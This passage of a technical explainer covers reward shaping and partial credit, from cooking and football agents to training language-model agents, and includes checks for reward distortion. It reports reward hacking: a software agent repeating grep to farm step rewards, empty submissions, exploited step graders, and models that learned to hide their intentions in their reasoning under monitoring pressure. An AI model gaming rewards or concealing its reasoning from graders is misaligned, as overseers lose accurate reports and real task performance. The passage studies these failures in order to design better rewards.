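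The method also requires a second set of estimates and a choice of *C*. Behboudian and colleagues tried several values and reported the best one for each kind of advice, which on the small grid was 50 for good advice and 5 for bad. A designer who knew the advice was bad would leave it out, and so would have no use for a value tuned to bad advice. With the wrong *C*, the agent should still recover from bad advice if it keeps exploring after the advice fades, but the experiments do not show how long that would take.

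### Letting match results choose the weights

A fixed schedule takes no account of how training is going. Liu, Lever and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Coordination Through Competition*, let results adjust the weights instead. They trained 32 agents to play simulated football, two against two, with teams drawn at random from the whole population. Each agent had rewards for scoring, for running towards the ball and for moving the ball towards the opponents' goal, and a penalty for conceding. In the fullest version of the method, every reward *rⱼ* had its own weight αⱼ and its own discount factor γⱼ, and the agent learned to maximize the expected value of

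Σ*ⱼ* αⱼ Σ*ₜ* γⱼ*ᵗ* *rⱼ*(*t*)

The weights and discount factors evolved as follows:

1. The program gives each agent an Elo rating, as in chess, based only on match results.
2. It regularly compares an agent with another chosen at random. If the ratings imply that the first would win less than 47 percent of the time, which means it is about 21 points behind, it copies the other's network.
3. For each weight, discount factor and learning setting, it has an even chance of taking the other agent's value.
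4. Each setting then has a 10 percent chance of a random change on a scale of about 20 percent.

The subtask rewards guide learning between comparisons, but a set of weights survives only if the agents trained with it win matches. The reward for running towards the ball quickly lost importance. The penalty for conceding fell towards zero and rose again near the end, so the agents learned to attack before they learned to defend.

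The discount factors also diverged. The agents came to value running towards the ball over a shorter period and the other three rewards over a longer one. A shorter period could help prevent loops in the kitchen. If a cook takes a dish every 4 steps forever, its dish rewards are worth about 76 points at a discount factor of 0.99 but only about 9 at 0.9. With the final reward still discounted at 0.99, the future deliveries in the earlier 40-step timetable are worth about 40 points, so delivering would be worth more than the loop.

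As the weights changed, the players went from all chasing the ball to spreading out and making more long passes. Liu, Lever and colleagues tested this by placing a teammate to the left or right of the player with the ball. Early in training, the agents completed 0 passes in 100 episodes with the teammate on one side and 31 with the teammate on the other. Late in training, they completed 76 and 56, respectively.

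We can't attribute all of this to the reward weights, because the learning rates and the exploration bonus were evolving too. When the researchers repeated one experiment three times, they singled out the critic's learning rate and the exploration bonus as the settings that changed consistently. Separate discount factors sped up learning at first, but the agents that used them ended up somewhat weaker against the fixed evaluation teams. The method also takes a lot of computation. It trains 32 agents at once, and each agent in the final tournament had processed at least 50 billion frames of experience, many of them more than once.

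### Learning the weight or the whole reward

A bi-level method treats the choice of weight as a learning problem of its own. The inner level trains the policy on the shaped return, and the outer level moves the weight in whichever direction increases the final reward:

*w* ← *w* + β × d*J*(π*w*)/d*w*

Here π*w* is the policy that results from training with weight *w*, *J* is its expected final reward, and β is the size of the step. The simplest way to estimate the slope is to train at two nearby weights. If cooks deliver 5.0 soups per episode at a weight of 0.5 and 5.2 at 0.6, the weight should rise. But if deliveries per episode have a standard deviation of 1 soup, the designer needs about 200 test episodes at each weight for that difference to be twice its standard error. Methods that calculate the slope directly avoid the second training run but require calculating how each policy update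 depends on the weight.

In *Learning to Shape Rewards using a Game of Two Partners*, Mguni, Jafferjee and colleagues (2023) describe a bi-level method, published by Hu and colleagues in 2020, that learns a coefficient for a shaping reward the designer supplies. The method alternates between updating the policy and updating the coefficient. Mguni and colleagues object that the designer must already have a useful shaping reward.

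Their own method, ROSA, learns the shaping reward from scratch. One agent, the Controller, learns the task. A second, the Shaper, observes the same states and decides when to add rewards and how large they should be. If the Shaper chooses the number *bₜ* at step *t*, the Controller receives an extra

*Fₜ* = *bₜ* − *bₜ*₋₁/γ

Suppose the Shaper chooses 3 when the first onion goes into the pot and 0 on the steps before and after. With γ = 0.99, the Controller gains 3 points and then loses 3.03 on the next step, and the two cancel exactly after discounting. The Shaper is in effect choosing a potential as training goes on, but the Controller loses each bonus one step later.

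The Shaper's return is the Controller's rewards, minus 1 point each time the Shaper switches the shaping on, plus a bonus when the Controller reaches a state it has rarely visited. The penalty encourages the Shaper to intervene only where shaping is likely to help. Mguni and colleagues prove that the method preserves the best policy and report that it outperformed earlier shaping methods in difficult tasks with rare rewards.

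ROSA requires a second learner, which must learn both when to intervene and how much to add. The Controller's reward also keeps changing while it learns. Mguni and colleagues warn that this can prevent learning from converging, and that a half-learned shaping reward can mislead the agent. Bahrpeyma considers the relationship between the speed of such changes and the stability of learning unresolved. ROSA also has only one Controller, so two cooks who learn separately would need an extended version.

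### Putting a floor under the final reward

A designer can also keep the subtask rewards but require the cooks to earn at least as much final reward as a reference policy. A standard way to enforce such a condition is to maximize

shaped return + λ(*J* − *J*ref)

where *J* is the cooks' expected final reward and *J*ref is the reference policy's. The program adjusts the multiplier λ according to how far the cooks fall short:

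λ ← max(0, λ + η(*J*ref − *J*))

At a weight of 1, the pair that makes seven soups but delivers only four has a shaped return of 199, compared with 185 for the pair that makes and delivers five. If the five-soup pair is the reference, the first pair's final reward is 20 points below the reference. With η = 0.05, one update raises λ from 0 to 1. The first pair now scores 199 − 20 = 179, and the second still scores 185. The update doubles the final reward, which has the same effect on the ranking as halving the weight of the subtask rewards. If the cooks later do better than the reference, λ falls and partial credit counts for more again.

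The floor is useful only if the reference is good. Training a second pair on the final reward alone can double the compute needed, and in a hard kitchen that pair may never deliver anything. Using an earlier version of the same cooks takes less compute, but the floor then only preserves the performance they have already reached. The program also has to keep measuring deliveries, and λ can overshoot if the measurements are noisy or out of date.

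### When there are no successes to measure

All the methods that adjust the reward by results need final rewards to compare, and in the hardest tasks there are none at the start. Suppose 32 pairs of untrained cooks make 100 attempts each, and one attempt in 100,000 succeeds. The chance that at least one pair delivers a soup is about 3 percent, and that pair would probably be lucky rather than better. Otherwise, all 32 pairs are tied at zero. It is easier to compare teams in football, because two bad teams can still produce a winner.

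The objection is weaker if the comparison comes after some training on partial credit. In the football experiment, agents had to process 2 billion frames before they could copy another agent. The outer loop therefore only needs successes from agents that have already learned with the starting weights. If agents trained with at least one of those weights make some soup, the loop can then adjust that weight.

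The methods behave differently before the first success. A bi-level method finds a slope of zero and leaves the weight unchanged. Under a floor, a reference that never delivers sets a requirement that every policy meets, so the cooks keep their full partial credit. That may help them learn, but it doesn't stop them from looping. ROSA's Shaper can still learn from its bonus for rarely visited states, although at that stage it encourages exploration in general. Policy-invariant explicit shaping needs no measurements, but its advice may end before the cooks make their first soup.

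If the outer loop counts full pots until deliveries begin, it will select the weights that fill the most pots, which may not be the ones that lead to delivered soup. A safer option is to make success easier, as Popov and colleagues did when they started some episodes with the brick already in the robot's gripper. If some episodes begin with a cooked soup in the pot, even poor cooks will make some deliveries for the program to compare. The designer can then start episodes from earlier stages as the cooks improve.

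## Partial credit in training language-model agents

A language model can act as an agent by writing text. In a software task, for example, the model reads a bug report, writes a command, receives the output, and continues until it submits a fix or runs out of turns. The state is the task description plus everything written so far, and the policy is the probability the model gives to each possible next token. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, reports that most training gives a single reward at the end, and nearly all of it uses a discount factor of 1. A model that never finishes a long task therefore has little to learn from, like a pair of cooks that never delivers a soup.

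### Learning from a group of attempts

In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the method described earlier that compares several attempts at one task, attempt *i* with score *rᵢ* gets the advantage

*Aᵢ* = (*rᵢ* − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Every token the model wrote in that attempt gets the same advantage, so the update encourages or discourages all of them together. To keep the policy from changing too fast, the algorithm stops pushing a token's probability further once it has moved by more than a set proportion, such as 20 percent.

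The group's average replaces the critic that many other algorithms train. This saves memory and computation, but the advantage does not indicate which action mattered. If the model finds a bug on turn 3, wastes six turns and fixes the bug on turn 10, all ten turns get equal credit.

### Why a potential disappears from the comparison

Potential-based shaping, the form of partial credit that leaves the best policy unchanged, has no effect on these whole-attempt scores. With a discount factor of 1 and a final potential of zero, the added rewards in an attempt sum to −Φ(*s*₀). All attempts in a group start from the same task description, so they all have the same Φ(*s*₀). If it is 3, every score falls by 3, and so does the average:

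(*rᵢ* − 3) − (average − 3) = *rᵢ* − average

The standard deviation also stays the same, so each advantage is what it would have been without shaping. If every attempt failed, they all still have the same score.

The designer can give failed attempts different scores by letting each one keep its last potential. The sum is then Φ(*sₙ*) − Φ(*s*₀), so the attempt that got furthest scores highest. But this rewards unfinished work, which changes the objective.

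Mismatched discounting can cause a worse problem. Suppose the program calculates each shaping reward with γ = 0.99 but adds the rewards up without discounting. Each attempt then also loses 1 percent of its current potential at every step. Among failed attempts, those that made progress early and kept it score lowest, and dividing by the standard deviation turns this small difference into a full-sized penalty.

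The other option is to give credit for single steps. If we compare actions by all the rewards that follow them, the potential cancels again, because it shifts the values of all actions in a state equally. For the potential to matter, the algorithm has to credit an action with the immediate change in potential and leave out the later changes that would offset it. The potential then serves as an estimate of how promising each state is, and if that estimate is bad, the agent will learn the wrong actions.

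### Four attempts that all fall short

Suppose a task has five subtasks, and four attempts complete 0, 2, 4 and 4 of them. The designer can score them all-or-nothing or by the fraction completed:

| Subtasks completed | All-or-nothing score | Advantage | Fractional score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.31 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | −0.26 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.78 |

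The model learns nothing from this group with all-or-nothing scores, but with fractional scores it learns to repeat what it did in the last two attempts, even though both failed.

Fractional scoring helps if the first four subtasks lead naturally to the fifth. Suppose the model reaches the fourth in half its attempts and completes the fifth in 2 percent of those, so it succeeds once in 100 attempts. If fractional scoring teaches it to reach the fourth subtask 95 percent of the time, its success rate nearly doubles, and the chance that a group of eight attempts contains a success rises from about 8 to 14 percent.

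Once most attempts reach the fourth subtask, a single success also means that completing only four counts against an attempt. If four attempts complete 4, 4, 4 and 5 subtasks, their advantages are −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and 1.5, exactly as under all-or-nothing scoring.

If every attempt ends after the fourth subtask, all of them score 0.8 and learning stops. By then, the model may reach that point in much the same way every time, which makes an accidental success less likely.

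Fractional scoring can also favour a method that makes the fifth subtask impossible. Suppose two attempts use the safe plan from the narrow kitchen, which always completes four subtasks, and two use the risky plan. One risky attempt completes all five subtasks and the other completes only one. The safe attempts each get an advantage of 0.29, while the risky ones get 0.87 and −1.44, or −0.29 on average. Training then favours the safe plan, even though only the risky plan can finish the task. All-or-nothing scores would give the risky attempts an average advantage of 0.5.

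The model's last action also shares the credit for the whole attempt. If the model completes four subtasks and then wrongly declares the task finished, the update reinforces that declaration too. An attempt that runs out of time while working on the fifth subtask gets the same credit, and with even a small penalty for long attempts, it would score lower than one that stopped after four.

When a model is trained to fix software, an obvious way to give partial credit is to reward the share of tests that pass. Suppose a project has 50 tests and a bug makes 2 of them fail. A model that submits no changes passes 48 tests and scores 0.96. A model that repairs one of the failures but breaks three other tests passes 46 and scores 0.92, so it would have scored higher by doing nothing. It would be safer to reward the share of the two originally failing tests that now pass, and to give no reward if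 the changes break any other test.

That removes the reward for doing nothing, but a model could still get half the credit by fixing the easier failure and stopping. Requiring all tests to pass avoids this, but the model then learns nothing from groups without a success. Which rule produces more working fixes depends on how often partial repairs lead to complete ones, which the arithmetic doesn't show. To find out, a designer would have to train the same model under both rules and compare the number of bugs it fixes completely.

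### Step rewards behind a gate

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Long-term Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Gated Rewards*, measured the effect of adding rewards for single steps directly to the total reward. They started with a small model (3 billion parameters) that had learned to imitate about 3,000 attempts by a stronger model, and used GRPO to train it to fix bugs in software projects. The model had 15 turns to run shell commands, edit files, search the web and submit its changes.

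The outcome reward was 10 points if the submitted changes passed the tests and 0 if they failed. The model lost 1 point for submitting without changing anything and 2 points for never submitting. It could also earn up to 0.4 points per turn: 0.1 for correct formatting, 0.1 for a command that ran without an error, and 0.2 for using a tool (0.1 if the tool was web search).

If we simply add these up, 15 turns of valid commands without a submission earn 6 − 2 = 4 points. A failed fix submitted on turn 5 earns 2, and it would have to come after turn 10 to earn more than never submitting. A working fix always earns more than 10 points, but the model solved 0.2 percent of the test tasks before this training, so it would rarely have received that reward.

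As training went on, the total reward rose while the outcome reward fell. Sun and colleagues found the model repeating a text-search command, `grep`, until its turns ran out. The model exploited the reward without fooling the program that checked the steps, because the commands were valid and earned points even though they did nothing to fix the bug.

Sun and colleagues' remedy, Gated Reward Accumulation, counts the step rewards only if the outcome reward reaches a threshold. In their main experiment, the model had to submit an actual change to the code, working or not. (Their printed formula would also exclude failed fixes, but their description and their tests of other thresholds imply that failed fixes count.) These are the results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of bugs from real projects:

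| Training | Submitted something or nothing | Submitted a change | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 47.6% | 19.6% | 0.2% |
| Step rewards added directly, 25 updates | 19.4% | 6.6% | 0.0% |
| Step rewards added directly, 100 updates | 1.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Gated, 25 updates | 67.0% | 23.8% | 0.2% |
| Gated, 75 updates | 93.8% | 22.4% | 0.2% |
| Gated, 100 updates | 80.6% | 17.2% | 0.2% |

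The gate prevented the collapse, but the model did not learn to fix more bugs. After 75 updates, it made a submission in 93.8 percent of attempts but had changed the code in only 22.4 percent. In another 71 percent, it made an empty submission, which carried a penalty of 1 point instead of 2. Most of the improvement therefore came from replacing the worst outcome with the second worst. On a second test set of 50 Linux crashes, the share of attempts with a submitted change rose from 12 to 42 percent, but the model still solved none of the crashes.

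The effect of step rewards depended on the threshold for counting them. When they always counted, submissions fell to zero after 75 updates. When they counted only if the submitted fix worked, submissions increased more slowly than when they counted for any submission. The step rewards apparently helped the model learn to submit, but Sun and colleagues do not report that any threshold raised the number of solved tasks.

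The main gate also lets a model that cannot fix the bug earn 6 points by changing one line, using up its turns on valid commands and submitting on turn 15. This might explain the increase in submitted changes on the Linux tasks, or the model might have made more genuine attempts that failed.

### Crediting progress on a website

In *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026) give credit for single steps instead. Their agent carries out tasks on websites, such as opening the first item on a to-do list. A larger model splits each task into subgoals, for example logging in, finding the list and opening the item. A checker then marks when the agent completes each subgoal.

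Their training method, MiRA, turns these marks into a smooth measure of progress. Suppose a successful attempt completes three subgoals at steps 2, 4 and 6 and ends at step 9. Progress rises in a straight line from one third at step 2 to two thirds at step 4, so step 3 counts as 0.5. The last stretch runs to the end of the attempt, which makes progress 0.87 at step 7. A network called the potential critic learns to predict these values, and the agent receives an extra reward of

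α × (*P*(*s*′) − *P*(*s*))

where *P* is the predicted progress and α is the weight. MiRA doesn't compare attempts within a group. A separate critic estimates the chance of final success from each state, and the algorithm combines a one-step estimate of each action's advantage with one based on the rest of the attempt. The extra reward can therefore distinguish one step from another even if the whole attempt fails.

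Wang and colleagues argue that the progress rewards do not bias the agent, partly because the critic for final success learns only from final success. But the advantage that trains the policy also includes the progress rewards. The formula does not set the last potential to zero, so a failed attempt that ends at predicted progress of 0.8 keeps that credit. The final reward is 1 point, so a small α would limit the damage, but the best policy could still change.

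The subgoals were useful but imperfect. In a set of recorded attempts, 79 percent of those that completed every subgoal succeeded at the task. Only 60 percent of successful attempts had completed every subgoal, because the agent sometimes found another route.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 website tasks, using a model with 12 billion parameters:

| Training | Success rate |
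|---|---|
| None | 6.4% |
| Imitating successful attempts | 30.9% |
| DigiRL, an earlier reinforcement learning method | 33.3% |
| WebRL, another earlier method | 35.1% |
| MiRA without the potential critic | about 35% |
| MiRA | 43.0% |

Much of the increase from 6.4 to 43.0 percent came from imitation, which all the reinforcement learning methods started from. The fairest measure of the progress rewards is the difference between results with and without the potential critic, which is about 8 percentage points, or 13 tasks. The benefit varied by website, with MiRA beating WebRL by 13 points on GitLab but doing no better on map tasks.

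The agents also failed differently. After imitation alone, about 33 percent of attempts got stuck partway, often repeating the same actions. With MiRA, this fell to about 21 percent, but the share that stopped with a wrong result rose to about 31 percent. Wang and colleagues suggest that training rewards successful endings so strongly that the agent learns to stop too early. They also blame the automatic judge, which often accepts the right final page without checking the details of the answer. They did not test either explanation. Part of the increase may come from attempts that would previously have got stuck but now end with a wrong result.

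### Learned graders for each step

Instead of listing subgoals, a designer can train a process reward model to grade each step, whereas an outcome reward model grades only the complete answer. In mathematics, a process reward model might give each line of a solution a score between 0 and 1. The designer can then use these scores to help choose the best of several finished answers or as rewards during training.

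A grader that is good for choosing answers may be a poor one for training. In their survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) conclude that process reward models, which grade each step, are often better than outcome reward models at selecting answers to problems with many steps. During reinforcement learning, however, outcome rewards can work better, and the model being trained may severely exploit the process reward model. This can happen because training keeps moving the model towards whatever the grader overrates, whereas selection only picks from a fixed set of answers.

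Liu and colleagues attribute the exploitation to noise in the step scores and conjecture that too few labelled steps might be the cause. More labels would not solve every problem, because the way the algorithm combines the scores also matters.

Suppose a grader scores four steps 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9, and the third step contains a serious mistake. The sum is 2.9. If the model adds five correct but pointless steps worth 0.9 each, the sum rises to 7.4, although the mistake is still there. If the algorithm uses the lowest score instead, the solution gets 0.2 with or without the extra steps.

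According to Yang and colleagues, Cheng and colleagues identified adding up the steps' scores as a primary cause of this kind of exploitation. Giving each step the lowest score from that step onward substantially reduced the problem, but improving any step other than the lowest-scoring one then earns nothing.

Some graders judge whether a step is correct, while others estimate the chance that the solution will end in the right answer. Adding up these estimates rewards the model for every step it spends in a promising position, just as the cook earns points for standing beside the serving area with a soup. Rewarding only changes in the estimate would avoid this. If the estimated chance of success rises from 0.4 to 0.7 and stays there for ten steps, the model earns 0.3 once.

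Yang and colleagues also describe experiments by Baker and colleagues in which the reward penalized undesirable reasoning in a model's written thoughts. Light pressure could improve performance, but strong pressure taught models to hide their intentions by writing harmless-looking text. Training a model against a grader that reads its reasoning can therefore make the grader less informative.

Yang and colleagues warn more generally that every added reward gives the model something new to exploit, and that a model might imitate careful reasoning by inserting transition words. This argument is plausible, but it describes a possibility, whereas Sun and colleagues recorded actual exploitation.

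### Finding milestones by comparing attempts

A group of attempts at a task contains some evidence about which steps matter. *MileGPO* (Qian, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this evidence to find milestones without a list of subgoals or a learned grader. It combines all the attempts into a graph in which each node is a state and each link is a move between states, so attempts that pass through the same state share a node.

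Suppose three of eight attempts to make a soup succeed, a rate of 37.5 percent. All eight put an onion in the pot, so reaching that state doesn't help predict which attempts will succeed. Four get the soup into a dish, and three of those deliver it. Their success rate of 75 percent is twice the overall rate, so a soup in a dish is a better milestone. The program also uses the number of successful attempts that visited a state and how well connected the state is in the graph.

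The algorithm can treat a state as a trap if it appears only in failed attempts and either several attempts visit it or one attempt keeps returning to it. An action earns credit for moving closer to a milestone and loses credit for moving closer to a trap. The algorithm compares each action with others taken from the same state, and a separate part of the advantage still depends on the outcome of the whole attempt.

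The final check gives a milestone more weight if the moves leading into it led to success more often than the alternatives from the same state, or if they bring the agent closer to the goal. For example, if one action from a state led to success in three of four attempts and the alternative in one of four, the first has an advantage of 50 percentage points.

Unlike ordinary potential-based shaping, the method ignores decreases in closeness, so an agent can move away from a milestone without penalty and earn credit for moving back, as in the bicycle experiment. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that their rule does not preserve the best policy. Comparing actions from the same state reduces the risk that the agent learns to step away and return, because at the milestone, moving on towards the goal earns more than stepping away.

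Qian and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on ALFWorld, where an agent does household tasks through text commands, and WebShop, where it has to find and buy a product that matches a description. In their own runs, the success rates were:

| Method | ALFWorld, unfamiliar settings | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| GiGPO, which compares actions from the same state | 90.2% | 76.2% |
| GraphGPO, which adds credit for being close to success | 91.5% | 74.8% |
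| MileGPO with all milestones weighted equally | 89.7% | 73.8% |
| MileGPO with milestones weighted by reliability | 90.9% | 77.2% |
| Full MileGPO | 94.6% | 78.6% |

Adding milestones without judging their quality made results slightly worse than GraphGPO's. Only the full method, MileGPO, beat both earlier methods on both tasks. Its advantage on WebShop is uncertain, because GraphGPO's originally published success rate was 78.7 percent, about the same as MileGPO's. Most results are averages over three random seeds used in testing, so they do not show how much success rates would vary between training runs.

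MileGPO also needs successful attempts to find milestones. In the group of attempts that completed 0, 2, 4 and 4 subtasks, none succeeded, so the program finds no milestones and can only penalize states that attempts keep revisiting. The method makes better use of groups with mixed results, but it does not replace partial credit for a model that always fails.

### Several models working on one answer

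When several models share a task, a score for the whole attempt doesn't show how much each model contributed. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) introduces SHARP, a method for teams in which a planner divides a question into parts and workers use tools to answer them. The planner and workers are all copies of the same model with different instructions.

Each agent's reward is a weighted sum of three amounts. The first is 1 point for the whole team if the final answer is correct. The second is up to 1 point for the share of the agent's tool calls that were valid. The third is the agent's marginal contribution. For a worker, this is a difference reward, which the program calculates by removing the worker's part and rescoring the attempt.

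Suppose the team answers correctly. Only Worker A found a fact without which the answer would be wrong, so A's contribution is 1. Workers B and C found the same second fact, so removing either worker alone wouldn't change the answer, and both get 0. If the team answers incorrectly but would have answered correctly without one worker's misleading result, that worker gets −1.

The name SHARP refers to Shapley values, but the program does not do the averaging they require. It removes one worker at a time from the full team and leaves the other workers' results unchanged. If worker B's search built on something worker A found, B's result stays when the program removes A, so A may get too little credit.

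The planner's contribution is a fixed multiple of its workers' average contribution, with negative contributions counted as zero. In the example, the average is one third. A planner could raise the average by sending out fewer unnecessary workers, but this part of its reward is the same whether a worker does harm or does nothing.

SHARP then compares each agent's total with the same agent's totals in the other attempts at that question. If every attempt fails and removing a worker would not have made any of them succeed, only the score for valid tool calls can differ. Normalization then gives that score full weight, so the agents may learn to make valid calls that do not help answer the question.

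A model with 8 billion parameters trained with SHARP answered an average of 32.6 percent of questions correctly across four question sets. MATPO, the strongest earlier method for training teams, reached 30.8 percent, and a single agent trained with GRPO reached 27.9 percent. SHARP led MATPO by about 1.8 percentage points, or 6 percent in relative terms. The paper's headline improvement of 14.05 percent over multi-agent methods does not measure SHARP's lead over the strongest of them.

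The gain was largest on MuSiQue, whose questions require several facts. Accuracy was 47.0 percent without marginal contributions, 47.6 when only the planner received them, 48.0 when only the workers did, and 50.8 when both did. On FRAMES, another of the four sets, SHARP beat MATPO by only 0.2 points.

With SHARP, the share of workers that harmed the answer fell from 5.5 to 4.4 percent, and the share that helped rose from 11.0 to 13.0 percent. More than 80 percent still had a marginal contribution of zero. Some of these workers were probably redundant, but others may have done useful work in attempts that failed for another reason, and both get the same marginal reward.

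## Testing whether agents still pursue the final objective

The cheapest checks for distortion need only a list of imagined episodes, while the most expensive involve training the agents again. In rough order of cost, a designer can:

| Check | What it needs | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Score a few written episodes | the reward program | loops and near-misses that outscore real success |
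| Go through a list of common design errors | a description of the task and the reward | missing conditions, wrong attitudes to risk |
| Measure the distance between the shaped and final rewards | both rewards and a sample of moves between states | how much the two rewards differ overall |
| Plot each reward separately | records from training | partial credit that grows without deliveries |
| Score the trained agents on the final reward and watch them | finished agents | what the agents actually learned |
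| Retrain without one subtask reward | several more training runs | which reward causes a problem |
| Test the agents with unfamiliar partners | agents from other training runs | skills that work only with one partner |

### Scoring episodes before training

The designer writes out a few episodes that agents might plausibly produce and calculates the shaped return of each. The list should include a loop, a near-miss and a slow success. For the kitchen, with 400 time steps and no discounting, it might look like this:

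| Episode | Final reward | Standard amounts, every dish paid | Standard amounts, only useful dishes paid | Half the standard amounts, only useful dishes paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten soups delivered | 200 | 370 | 370 | 285 |
| Three soups delivered | 60 | 111 | 111 | 85.5 |
| Seven soups put in dishes, none delivered | 0 | 119 | 119 | 59.5 |
| A dish taken 100 times, no soup | 0 | 300 | 0 | 0 |

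If the cooks earn points for every dish, the loop scores far more than three delivered soups. Rewarding only useful dishes removes the loop, but the near-miss still scores slightly more than the slow success. The three delivered soups score higher than the near-miss only if the weight is also below about 0.88. A designer who had compared only the best episode with the loop would have missed the problem with the near-miss.

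Running the episodes through the actual reward program is safer than adding up the points by hand, because the program may contain mistakes. For example, the soup potential should give each of these episodes exactly its final reward. But if the program adds up the potential of every soup and doesn't reset it when time runs out, the near-miss scores 119 and the slow success scores 60.

No list of episodes can prove a reward is safe. Unless the subtask rewards preserve the final objective's ranking of all policies, they will put some pair in the wrong order. The designer should therefore focus on behaviour that agents are likely to find, especially anything they could learn before they can complete the whole task.

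### Eight checks from self-driving cars

Knox and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, included this kind of comparison in a list of eight sanity checks. They developed the list for self-driving cars, but most of it applies to other tasks:

| Question | Example from the kitchen |
|---|---|
| Does the reward pay for a way of working, not only for results? | Points for onions are shaping, so the designer should define them separately from the points for soup |
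| Does it rank episodes as people would? | Seven undelivered soups outscore three delivered ones |
| Does it accept the right amount of risk? | A certain near-miss can outscore a risky attempt to deliver |
| Can agents learn a loophole? | A cook takes the same dish over and over |
| Does it leave out something important? | A worthless mixed soup earns as much as a correct one |
| Does it count the same result twice? | The third onion and the full pot each earn a bonus |
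| Did the designer tune it until the agents performed well? | The weights may suit only one floor plan or algorithm |
| Is the description of the task incomplete? | The designer has not stated the discount factor or what happens when time runs out |

Knox and colleagues treat a failure on any of the first four checks as a problem with the reward, and a failure on the last four as a warning that the designer should investigate.

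To check the attitude to risk, the designer compares a certain outcome with a gamble. Suppose the cooks have time for one more soup. They can stop safely with a soup in a dish, which earns 17 points, or attempt a delivery that earns 37 points if it works and 3 if they block each other after the first onion. The two choices have the same average score when

17 = 37*p* + 3(1 − *p*)

This gives a success probability *p* of about 0.41, which Knox and colleagues call the indifference point. Below it, stopping earns the higher shaped return. If only delivered soup has value, this reward makes the cooks much too cautious.

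Knox and colleagues found the opposite error in research on self-driving cars. They reviewed 19 publications and studied 10 closely. For nine of the ten, they could compare the scores for a car that crashes halfway to its destination and one that stays parked. Seven of the nine reward functions scored the crash higher. None of the nine required safer driving than the researchers' rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American, although one was for a racing game, where real road safety is the wrong standard.

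Partial credit for distance can also give equal scores to better and worse outcomes. Knox and colleagues compare a car that always stops halfway with one that completes half its trips and never starts the others. Both make the same average progress, but the researchers would much rather use a taxi service that cancels half the time than one that always drops them off halfway.

Some of these checks are hard to do by hand. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that people cannot realistically check every way a driving reward might encourage bad behaviour. It suggests starting with programs that automatically generate critical driving scenarios. Similarly, a program could generate thousands of kitchen episodes and find pairs in which the episode with fewer deliveries has the higher shaped return. The designer would still have to judge which of those pairs matter.

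### Measuring the distance between rewards

A designer can also compare two reward functions mathematically, without training any agents. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduced a measure for this called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). EPIC ignores potential-based shaping and multiplication of the whole reward by a positive constant, because neither changes the best policy.

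The calculation first removes potential-based shaping from each reward *R* by replacing it with

*C*(*R*) = *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + average of [γ*R*(*s*′, *A*, *S*′) − *R*(*s*, *A*, *S*′) − γ*R*(*S*, *A*, *S*′)]

The capital letters *S*, *A* and *S*′ stand for states and actions drawn at random. If a potential adds points for entering a state, it also subtracts points for leaving it, so the average cancels its effect. The program then takes a sample of moves between states, called the coverage distribution, and calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards. The distance is

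*D* = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

It is 0 if the rewards agree completely after these adjustments, about 0.71 if they are uncorrelated, and 1 if they are exact opposites.

*Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses a special case in which each reward depends only on the state the agent has just reached. The adjustment then has no effect on the correlation, so the program can compare the original rewards directly. The standard kitchen rewards have this form if each state records what has just happened.

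Suppose we sample a 400-step episode in which the cooks deliver ten soups. Measured this way, the distance between the standard shaped reward and the final reward is about 0.18. If we instead sample 10,000 steps by untrained cooks, who place 100 onions, take 100 dishes, take five soups and deliver one, the distance is about 0.54, because most of the rewarded events are now subtasks. Gleave and colleagues found that EPIC gave similar results across the range of samples they tried, but a designer should still choose a sample that includes all realistic situations.

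They also proved a limit on how much reward an agent can lose by following the best policy for the wrong reward function. The limit shrinks to zero as the distance does, but it can be very loose because it includes a factor of 16/(1 − γ), which is 1,600 at a discount factor of 0.99.

EPIC does not use the rules of the environment, so it cannot account for whether cooks can return a dish to the dispenser, which the dish loop depends on. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) introduced a family of measures that do use those rules, called Standardised Reward Comparison. They adjust each reward for potential-based shaping and for any differences that average out over the possible next states, then rescale the rewards to a standard size and measure the distance between them.

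Skalse, Motwani and colleagues proved that a STARC distance between two reward functions gives both an upper and a lower limit on the worst loss from optimizing one instead of the other. They object that EPIC's guarantee covers only the best policies, which real training usually doesn't produce. Gleave and colleagues had already pointed out that no measure can give a lower limit for every environment. If an agent's actions had no effect, for example, every policy would earn the same, however different the two rewards were. STARC avoids this problem by measuring the distance for a particular environment.

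These measures are most useful for comparing candidate rewards or checking a reward learned from data. For a short list of kitchen rewards, the written episodes are more informative, because a distance of 0.18 doesn't show whether the difference comes from the onions, the dishes or the soups. Gleave and colleagues found in experiments that EPIC distance predicted how successful training on a reward would be, but neither measure guarantees what an agent will learn in a limited training run.

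### Plotting the rewards separately during training

The shaped return can rise steadily while the agents get worse at the task. The designer should therefore plot the final reward and every subtask reward on separate curves. The invented figures below are average counts per episode for a pair of cooks that earns credit for every dish:

| Training steps | Onions placed | Dishes taken | Soups taken | Soups delivered | Shaped return |
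|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 9 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 95 |
| 2 million | 12 | 30 | 3 | 2 | 181 |
| 3 million | 6 | 70 | 1 | 1 | 253 |

The shaped return makes training look successful, but the separate counts show the warning pattern of partial credit rising while final success stays flat or falls. They also suggest the cause, since a soup needs only one dish but the cooks go from taking 3 dishes per delivered soup to taking 70. Sun and colleagues saw the same pattern when their software agent collected more and more points for valid commands without solving more bugs.

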